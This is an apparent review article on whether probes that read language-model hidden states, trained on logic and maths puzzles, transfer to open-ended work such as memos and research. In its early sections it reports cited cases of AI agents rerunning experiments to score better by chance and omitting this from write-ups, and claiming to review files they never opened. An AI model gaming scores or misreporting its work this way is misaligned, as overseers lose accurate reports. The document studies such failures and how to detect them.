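# Whether Internal Signatures of Reasoning Found on Puzzles Transfer to Open-Ended Tasks

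## Puzzles, open-ended tasks and probes

Probing is a technique for finding out what a language model has computed but may not have written down. As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers, such as whether the model's latest reasoning step is correct. If the probe succeeds, they say they have found an internal signature of correct or faulty reasoning. Most of this work uses puzzles (logic puzzles, arithmetic, mathematics problems) because a program can check the answers. It is much less certain whether a probe trained on puzzles also works on open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable outputs and no exact checker.

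The uncertainty matters because models now do long research and office work that people still have to check because no exact checker covers it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its own employees. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe another Epoch AI test, in which two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran near-identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of their methods, though Owen and Bye note that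 they contained little that was directly untrue.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, each layer outputs one vector of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this research, the vector has 4,096 entries. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In a long trace, the model may reach an answer, write that it could be wrong, try another method and reach a different answer.

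A linear probe turns one hidden state *h* into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* holds one weight for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe outputs 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, and about 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the outputs fit the training labels as well as possible. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it.

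Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, followed a typical procedure. They collected traces from open reasoning models on mathematics and logic problems and split each trace where a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. A second language model extracted the answer from each piece and labelled it right or wrong by comparing it with the true answer. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the last layer's hidden state at the piece's last token, and tested it on held-out problems. They allowed the probe a hidden layer, but in many cases they found through their search that a linear probe was the best choice.

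A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction when it introduces its linear probes.

### Scoring a probe

A probe's accuracy can be misleading when most cases have the same label. In Zhang and colleagues' training data for the MATH benchmark, 84% of one model's intermediate answers were correct, so a probe that labeled every answer correct would have been 84% accurate. Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

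Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. The probe, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct, gives the right answers 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.25, and the wrong ones 0.75, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

A probe is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example, the five highest scores average 0.80, and four of those five answers are correct. The five lowest average 0.20, and one of those five is correct. The probe is therefore perfectly calibrated on this coarse check.

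Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.88. But the top five answers now average 0.40 although 80% of them are correct, and the bottom five average 0.10 although 20% are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, and it rises from 0 to 0.25. Anyone who had decided beforehand to accept answers scoring above 0.5 would have accepted five under the old scores, four of them correct, but would accept none under the new ones.

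This matters when someone acts on the scores. A detector is a probe with a threshold, used to flag outputs for some action. Zhang and colleagues built one that stopped the model's reasoning once the probe's confidence in an answer passed 0.85. On MATH, it cut generated text by about 24%, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. A fixed threshold depends on a score meaning the same thing on a new task, which a high AUROC on that task would not guarantee.

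### Why puzzles are the usual training ground

The logic-grid puzzle is a good example of a puzzle task. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a small one with three houses in a row. Each house has an occupant (Eric, Peter or Arnold), a drink (milk, water or tea) and a hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). The six clues are these:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
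- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so cannot be in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. Eric is therefore in the third house with the milk, and the cook is in the second. That places Arnold in the second house and Peter in the first, and the remaining drinks and hobbies follow. The clues reduce the (3!)³ = 216 possible grids to one. If a model's trace includes the statement that Eric lives in the second house, a program can check it against the finished grid and mark it wrong.

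Atanas and Liu (2025), in *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability*, labelled reasoning steps in this way. Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.6% of 10,000 tiny arrangement puzzles, each with two people. A parser extracted each claim about who sat where or wore what and compared it with the solution. A small neural network, given the hidden states from the last five tokens of each claim, then separated true claims from false ones with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Puzzles that differ only in names, colours and clue order are logically the same, so Atanas and Liu kept all such copies together in either the training data or the test data.

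Puzzles are also easy to generate, and their difficulty is adjustable. Lin and colleagues' generator fills in a random grid, lists every clue that is true of it, and removes clues as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, which ranges from 4 for the smallest size in their collection to more than 10^17 for the largest. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) has since added 400 bigger puzzles. Adjustable difficulty is useful for probing because a model that solves every puzzle produces no wrong steps to learn from, and the researcher can then enlarge the puzzles until it starts making mistakes.

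The same approach works in many areas besides grids. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for algebra, geometry, logic, games and other areas, each with its own checker and a practically unlimited supply of items. Some settings change only the presentation, such as variable names, and not the difficulty. When a problem has several valid solutions, a checker can still mark each one right or wrong, and *ReSyn* (2026) points out that one checker can serve many instances of a problem. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators work less well where answers are unstructured, and that checkers can miss qualities people care about.

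### What changes on an open-ended task

Unlike the grid, a request for a memo advising a city on whether to charge drivers for entering the centre may have two good answers that recommend opposite things. A program could check the memo's traffic figures, but not whether the memo had dealt with the most important objection. If the city follows the advice, the results will come in years later and will be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

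Research write-ups raise the same difficulty, and a recent study tried to grade them properly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that run programs and act over many steps) the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Among other faults, the agents had tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some hand-picked and some synthetic, and had presented weak negative results as substantive findings. None of these faults is a simple false statement, as "Eric lives in the second house" can be in a puzzle.

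Moving a probe from a grid puzzle to a memo or research paper changes the inputs, what the label means and how the model fails. These changes are worth distinguishing because a probe could still work after one of them but not another.

The inputs differ in topic, length and format, and they differ a good deal even between benchmarks with answer keys. For one of Zhang and colleagues' models, the pieces of reasoning on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, were about five times as long as those on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The share of correct answers fell from 71% on GSM8K to 35% on AIME. A probe can also detect only the format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three types of reasoning perfectly, but differences in task layout fully explained this. Studies therefore need external baselines, which are predictors that use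 features such as length or question difficulty but not the model's hidden states.

The label "wrong" also changes meaning between puzzles and open-ended tasks. In a puzzle, it means that a statement conflicts with the solution, while in a memo or a paper it means something closer to poor judgement, which a person has to assess. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 800 agent runs on 100 research tasks, three experts labelled a sample of the runs. They agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the report, than on failures of judgement. A direction in hidden-state space that marks conflict with a puzzle's clues may not also mark a conclusion based on too little evidence. Labelling hidden states is also difficult because a verdict of "reject" applies to a whole paper, and it is unclear which of the many thousands of hidden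 states behind the paper should carry that label.

Models also fail differently on puzzles and open-ended tasks. A puzzle gives the model every clue, so its mistakes are slips and bad deductions. Research agents often go wrong before they deduce anything. In the taxonomy of failures in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), gathering too little outside information accounts for 16.3% of failures and failed verification for 8.7%, and fabricated content has its own category. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. This failure can't occur on a logic grid, which has no files to open. It is also hard to study with a probe, because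 skipping a file produces no text to score, although the probe can score a later claim to have read it.

Other failures are errors of interpretation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

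Most of the available evidence on transfer, meaning a probe's performance without refitting on a kind of task absent from its training data, comes from moving probes between benchmarks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks and scored it on the other 24. For both models studied, the results were better than chance in 587 of the 600 pairings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. This kind of test shows whether a probe works on new inputs, but only partly whether it works on new kinds of failure. An arithmetic slip differs from a misjudged question about causes, but neither resembles failing to read a file during an open-ended task. The test also doesn't change what the label means, because every task still has an answer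 key, so even perfect scores wouldn't show whether the probes respond to poor judgement.

To test transfer directly, researchers would fit the detector and choose its threshold using only puzzles, then freeze both. They would then run the detector on open-ended work that qualified people have judged, alongside external baselines that use only the text, its length or the difficulty of the question. They would check whether the detector finds more of the bad work than the baselines do for the same number of false alarms.

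## What has been decoded from models solving puzzles

Researchers have trained probes to predict five main things about a model solving a puzzle: the value of a variable, the solution, whether a step is correct, which answer the model will give, and how far through its trace it is. A program can supply all five labels for a puzzle, but some of them don't exist for an open-ended task, so a probe for those labels has nothing to predict there.

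### The values of variables

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when a model works out each quantity in a chain of sums. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) One of their problems has this form:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

In one of Kudo and colleagues' problems, the model reads A = 1 + B before the equation for B, so it can't compute A yet. Given three worked examples, it writes six equations. It copies the two it was given, works out that B = 5, repeats the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B, and ends with A = 6. Kudo and colleagues varied the letters, digits and signs but kept the format fixed. They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value, a single digit. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for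 testing, and no sum appeared in both sets.

While the open model Qwen2.5-7B was still reading the problem, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. Once the model was writing, both were right nearly 100% of the time. The probes for B first passed 90% during the equation B = 5, and those for A during A = 6. The timing was the same in the other eight models. For five of the nine models, the best probe for A scored exactly 17.8% during reading, which is probably what a probe would score by always predicting the most common digit. These models apparently had not worked out A before they started writing, and the signature appeared only a few tokens before the text.

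Such probes mostly find values needed for the answer. When the problem included an irrelevant third equation, C = 4 + 5, probe accuracy for C never rose above 44% in Qwen2.5-7B. Value probes might also help expose errors. When the small model Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often identified the correct value at an earlier token.

Values are somewhat harder to decode when the problem is written in ordinary language. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes read the hidden state at the equals sign of each calculation in a word problem. The best probes recovered the correct result 80% to 90% of the time, a little less than on bare arithmetic. The simplest linear probe did poorly.

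What probes can decode also depends on which variable they target. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, only on Sudoku solutions written out move by move. It completed 97.5% of new grids. Their probes for the digit in each cell peaked at about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers. The network had organised its hidden states around rows, columns and boxes, the units that the rules of Sudoku apply to. Kniazev and Fijalkow could guess which variables to probe because they knew the rules, but nobody has a comparable list of variables for an open-ended task such as writing a policy memo.

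They also took the row, column and box probes fitted at the end of the clues and ran them unchanged on later stages of the same puzzles. Accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up, although AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers. By then almost every digit was present in almost every row, column and box, so the threshold learned on sparse grids was wrong. A fixed threshold can therefore fail within a single puzzle even when the direction in hidden-state space still separates the classes perfectly.

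A memo on charging drivers to enter a city contains some variables, such as the forecast fall in traffic. In principle, a probe could show that the model had computed one figure and written another. But Kudo and colleagues' probes are each specific to one variable at one position in a fixed format, and a memo has no such position. The method could be reused with new probes and new labels, but that wouldn't be transfer.

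### The solution before any reasoning

A model might hold some information about the whole solution before it writes a word. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, looked for it in four tasks:

- zebra puzzles, which are logic grids like the one with Eric, Peter and Arnold;
- MuseD, which requires chains of syllogisms (all W are Rho, all Rho are S, and so on);
- the MATH benchmark;
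- HaluEval, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues turned every item into a true-or-false question and a multiple-choice question. For a zebra puzzle, the true-or-false question might be whether Alice lives in House 1. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the final token, after the problem and the candidate answer. It also learns a small adjustment to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, so it is not strictly linear. They call the probe's accuracy "representation quality" and compare it with generation accuracy, how often the model's written answer is right.

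The table gives their results for the hardest true-or-false version of each task, where guessing scores 50%. Each gain is the largest that any further-trained model in the Qwen2.5-7B family achieved over the base model, in percentage points.

| Task | Base model's probe accuracy before reasoning | Largest gain in probe accuracy | Largest gain in generation accuracy | Probe accuracy during reasoning (strong reasoning models) |
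|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 60% | 2 | 30 | rises |
| MuseD | 92% | 4 | 20 | falls |
| MATH | 65% | 11 | 49 | rises |
| HaluEval | 60% | 2 | 11 | roughly flat |

On all four tasks, further training improved the written answers at least four times as much as it improved the probe's accuracy before reasoning. In 10 of the 16 task versions, this early probe was also more accurate than the written answers. How reasoning affects probe accuracy depends on the task. Accuracy rises on zebra puzzles and MATH, where there is something left to work out. On MuseD, it starts near 100%, so it can hardly rise, and reasoning lowers it.

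The MuseD scores should be read with some caution. As a control, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. It scored near the guessing rate on most tasks, but on the two easier multiple-choice versions of MuseD it reached 55% and 57%, against 25% for guessing. Some of the accuracy on those versions must therefore come from regularities in the puzzles that the probe itself learned.

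The early signature barely predicts whether the model will go on to answer correctly, which matters more for a detector. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the probability that the probe gave to the right answer to separate correct from incorrect written answers. On the hardest versions, with two models, AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.61 before the reasoning and between 0.62 and 0.95 after it. This improvement seems to depend on the content of the reasoning. The probe did not improve when they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, repetitions of the question or reasoning about another problem, but it did when they gave the base model reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. A late probe may therefore be picking up conclusions already in the text, which a baseline that uses only the text might also find.

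This label is hard to create even for short answers. MATH answers can be any number or expression, so Zhang, Li and colleagues used a program to generate wrong ones. If the question is the value of 2x² + 3x + 4 when x = −2, the probe might have to choose between 6 and 7. HaluEval's false answers were originally much longer than the true ones, so they had GPT-4o shorten them to keep the probe from simply learning length. To do the same for the traffic memo, someone would have to establish which recommendation was right, which is often impossible, and then write a wrong memo that was otherwise just as good.

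### Correct and incorrect steps

Labels for single steps are more promising because a long document can contain many checkable claims. Atanas and Liu's arrangement-puzzle classifier is a simple example. They trained it on 7,544 puzzles and tested it on 1,141, and it was over 80% accurate at most of the model's layers. The middle and later layers gave the best results. Combining the five best layers added little, which suggests that they hold much the same information.

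Atanas and Liu also checked whether the hidden states depend on a puzzle's logic or only on its wording. They compared the states for paired lines. Some pairs were the same sentence in two logically different puzzles, while others had different names and colours but played the same part in logically identical puzzles. The identical sentences had more similar states in the first layers, but the logically equivalent ones did in roughly layers 10 to 20. This is encouraging for transfer between puzzles of this type, since changing the names would matter less. It doesn't show that the direction for a false claim is the same in another kind of task, which they say they did not test.

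The 80% figure may also overstate how well the classifier works, because the model solved about two-thirds of the puzzles and so presumably made more true claims than false ones.

Another limitation is that the label records whether a claim matches the finished arrangement, not whether the model had good grounds for it. With two people and two seats, a guess about who sits on the left is right half the time, and the parser marks a lucky guess as correct. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar label for puzzle-solving networks that do not work in language, marking each cell of a grid as right or wrong regardless of how the network arrived at it. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, its linear probes predicted with up to 97.7% accuracy whether each cell was correct.

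In open-ended work, the grounds for a conclusion often matter most. A research agent that draws a conclusion from a few hand-picked examples has reasoned badly even if the conclusion is true. Memos and papers do contain the kinds of errors found in puzzles, such as a miscalculated percentage or a sentence that contradicts its source, and a person can label those one by one. A step detector could reasonably target these errors first. The same is true of probes that predict whether a whole answer is correct and methods that look for errors in a model's internal circuits, since both take their labels from an answer key.

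### The answer a model has settled on

Some probes predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall. They also tested the same probes on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The label is the letter, from A to D, that the model eventually chooses.

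An ordinary linear probe on one token's hidden state was right 32% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, close to the 28% or so expected by chance. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their hidden states. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. The difference suggests that information about the answer is concentrated at certain tokens. The early-stopping probe of Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reading the hidden state only at the end of a piece of reasoning that contained an answer.

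Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe with a second language model that read the trace and reported when the text indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, both started low and improved together. Their rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues deliberating in text after its answer has become predictable with high confidence.

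This fits with Kudo and colleagues' finding that the answer to a multi-step sum was not decodable until the model had written most of the steps. A recall question often requires no steps, so the answer can be present from the beginning.

The probe can also save computation by stopping the model once its confidence passes a threshold. In summary, Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 show a slightly larger loss of accuracy. With a 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux, the model kept 97% of its original accuracy and generated 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% and generated 50% fewer tokens. Comparing thresholds in this way requires an answer key.

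The GPQA-Diamond results involve some transfer, because the probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux. The transfer is limited, since both benchmarks have four lettered options and the probes were still predicting one of four letters. Probe accuracy over the whole trace was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and extra training on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference. Some of the drop from MMLU-Redux is expected because on hard questions the model often has not yet settled on an answer. DeepSeek-R1's probe remained well calibrated, while GPT-OSS's became overconfident.

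Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate hidden states, which gives a probability for each possible next token. They counted the model as settled when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, these two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement was between 70% and 81% on GPQA-Diamond for every model, but never above 37% on ProsQA, a planning task.

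Difficulty can't explain all of this variation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, four models had agreement of about 90% and the other five were below 26%. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored 90%, 19% and 90%, and there is no obvious reason for the middle one to be so different. The method also checks only for the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as undecided. It also requires a known answer token, which an essay doesn't have.

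The label that Boppana and colleagues used is easier to extend, because it comes from the model's own behaviour. A researcher could interrupt a model halfway through its work on the traffic memo, ask what it would recommend, and compare the answer with the finished memo, without knowing whether the charge is a good idea. The researcher would still have to decide when two recommendations count as the same, since "charge lorries only" is neither a yes nor a no. *Drop the Act* (2026) has already taken the idea beyond multiple choice. Its scores for performative reasoning in the baseline models were 0.527 on tool use, 0.267 on programming problems and only 0.016 on MMLU-Redux. Boppana and colleagues found a great deal of performative reasoning on MMLU-Redux, so the two studies' measures are evidently not interchangeable.

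Even a perfect signature of commitment would not detect errors, because a model can settle early on a good answer. Early commitment may still be a reason to look more closely at a memo that describes weighing the alternatives.

### Progress through a trace

Progress is the easiest label to produce for any task. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. In a trace of 8,000 tokens, for example, token 2,000 is 25% of the way through, so it belongs to the third part. They used three small reasoning models and about 25,000 questions from OpenR1-Math, a mathematics dataset.

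The best probe for each model read a middle layer. It was right 31% of the time for DeepScaleR-1.5B, 30% for Qwen3-0.6B and 36% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% for guessing. Most misses were close, with an average error of 1.1 parts for Qwen3-4B. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, the same probes' accuracy fell to 13%, 25% and 21% respectively, and Qwen3-4B's average error rose to 2.0 parts.

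One would expect such a drop if the probes had partly learned to count tokens. A probe trained only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens may treat token 15,000 as nearly the end, even when the trace is 30,000 tokens long. Simple baselines support this explanation. On other mathematics benchmarks, in traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe for Qwen3-0.6B gave progress estimates that were off by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for a baseline that extrapolated from token position and the model's previous progress report. The probe therefore probably captures some information beyond length, but not much.

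Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because trace length is partly random. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues restarted the models from the same partial trace eight times and measured how much the implied progress varied. The average deviation was 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and about 6 for the two smaller models, well below the probes' errors.

They also trained the models, again only on mathematics, to write progress estimates into their traces, and tested them on logic puzzles and other non-mathematical tasks. The estimates were about as accurate there as on mathematics. However, baselines that used only token position and typical trace length often did better, so this is weak evidence that the models had learned to judge progress in general.

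An essay or research project has a beginning and an end, so once the model has finished, a program can label its trace in exactly the same way, without anyone judging the result. But the label measures the share of the text written, which can differ from the share of the work done. If an agent stops after opening half of the files it was supposed to review, the label at its last token is still 100%. To catch that failure, a probe would need a label for how much of the task the model had completed, and someone would have to define that label separately for each kind of task.

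## Moving correctness probes between logic, mathematics and facts

Logic, mathematics and factual questions all have answer keys, so researchers can train a correctness probe on one and test it on another. The probes often still rank right answers above wrong ones, even when moved from logic to mathematics. The thresholds used to classify answers as right or wrong transfer much less reliably.

### From logic to mathematics and back

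Zhang and colleagues, who built the early-stopping detector described earlier, ran this test on six open reasoning models: QwQ-32B and five versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and KnowLogic, a set of 5,400 computer-generated multiple-choice logic questions. As before, each probe read the hidden state at the end of a piece of reasoning that contained an answer. Each training set had at most 1,000 problems, but most traces contain several answers, so there were 6,000 to 8,000 labelled answers per dataset for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model they describe most fully.

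The table gives the results for that model. The first number in each cell is the AUROC and the second is the expected calibration error.

| Probe's training data | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
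| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic (logic) | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | – |

The logic-trained probe ranks mathematics answers fairly well. It scores 0.77 on GSM8K, where a probe trained on GSM8K scores 0.82, and 0.74 on MATH, where a probe trained on MATH scores 0.84. Scores are much lower in the other direction, at 0.56 for the GSM8K-trained probe and 0.63 for the MATH-trained probe, but even the logic-trained probe scores only 0.67 on logic. A fairer measure is the share of the in-domain probe's advantage over guessing that a transferred probe keeps. The MATH-trained probe keeps 0.13 of 0.17 on logic, or about three-quarters, and the logic-trained probe keeps about the same share on MATH. The GSM8K-trained probe keeps only about a third on logic.

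The logic-trained probe also separates right from wrong answers better on all three mathematics sets than on logic. Its low score on logic is therefore probably due more to the logic questions than to the direction it learned. One possible reason is that lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions count as correct.

Its AUROC of 0.81 on AIME is slightly above the in-domain score, but the difference may be noise because the test has only 30 problems. The model gave 323 intermediate answers to them, and the in-domain probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of these, or some 38, were right. With so few right answers, many of them to the same few problems, the AUROC could easily be off by several hundredths.

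Results for the other models are similar on average but vary a lot. Over all six, the mean AUROC was 0.82 between GSM8K and MATH, 0.78 from logic to those two sets, and 0.66 from those two sets to logic. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the logic-trained probe reached 0.89 on MATH. With QwQ-32B, the MATH-trained probe scored only 0.55 on GSM8K, which was worse than the logic-trained probe's 0.61. So even a move between two mathematics benchmarks can fail. (Zhang and colleagues' tables for the other five models repeat nearly the same in-domain scores for each, so the losses listed there are unreliable.)

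### Why a ranking can survive when a threshold fails

The logic-trained probe had a calibration error of 0.31 on AIME, although it ranked the answers well. To see how this can happen, suppose that moving to a new task adds the same vector *d* to every hidden state. The sum inside the probe becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

Every answer's sum changes by the same amount, w·d, so the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. But if w·d is 2, an answer that would have scored 0.5 scores 0.88, and a detector with a threshold of 0.85 accepts it. Such a shift is plausible here because logic and mathematics occupy visibly different regions in Zhang and colleagues' plot of the hidden states.

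A threshold can also fail without any such shift, simply because the model is right less often on the new task. In the logic training data, 44% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's intermediate answers were right, compared with about 12% on the AIME test. Suppose the probe was calibrated on logic, and that right answers produce the same spread of scores on both tasks, as do wrong answers. Bayes' rule then gives the correction, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)):

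correct log-odds = probe's log-odds + log(0.12/0.88) − log(0.44/0.56)

The last two terms add up to about −1.75. An answer the probe scores at 0.85 is then right only about half the time, and one it scores at 0.5 about 15% of the time. The correction is the same for every answer, so the ranking again doesn't change.

This explanation fits several of the calibration errors. If the logic-trained probe's average score had stayed at 0.44 on AIME, it would have been 0.32 too high, which is close to the calibration error of 0.31. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was right on 21% of the logic training answers and, by the same calculation as before, about 15% of the AIME test answers. Its logic-trained probe had a calibration error of only 0.05 on AIME, but 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH, where about two-thirds of the model's training answers were right.

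Other probes' scores partly adjusted, without correction, to the share of right answers in the new dataset. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right on 42% of the logic training answers and 76% of the GSM8K ones, yet its logic-trained probe had a calibration error of only 0.07 on GSM8K. The MATH-trained probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on answers that were 77% right. Its average score on AIME was at most about 0.40, because the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the average score and the share of right answers. That average was well below 0.77 but still above the 12% of AIME answers that were right.

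Studies of other kinds of confidence score have found similar failures. *SCOPE* (2026) sets thresholds for language models that judge which of two answers is better, aiming to keep errors among the accepted judgements to 10%. A threshold set on an easy benchmark allowed up to 20% errors on a harder one. A threshold set on the harder benchmark was stricter than necessary on the easy one, with errors between 3.5% and 6.7%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, was so strict on another, ARC-Challenge, that the method accepted no answers from the Qwen and Gemma models.

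The usual remedy is to adjust the scores using labelled examples from the new task, and a few may be enough. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied 1,176 transfers of score adjustments for 13 language-model judges. Adjustments fitted on the old task had what they call a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for those fitted on only 16 labels from the new task. They also found that the same difference in accuracy between two tasks could lead to opposite outcomes, so knowing how much harder the new task is does not remove the need for labels from it.

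### From trivia to mathematics

The probes so far read the hidden state after the model had reached an answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, instead read it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the coming answer would be right. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages:

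w = μ_true − μ_false

The score is how far a new question's hidden state lies along *w*, measured from the midpoint between the averages. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large and varied set of trivia questions, and used part of that set to choose the best layer for each model. They then tested the probe on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", on GSM8K, and on three narrower factual sets, which ask which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic gold medal.

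| Model | Layer read | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
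| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The probe trained on trivia works on the other factual datasets, though rather weakly on medals, and is close to guessing on GSM8K. Mathematical content can't be the only reason for the low GSM8K score, because the probe scores at least 0.78 on simple sums. Unlike the sums, GSM8K problems take several steps, and their answers depend on the results of those steps.

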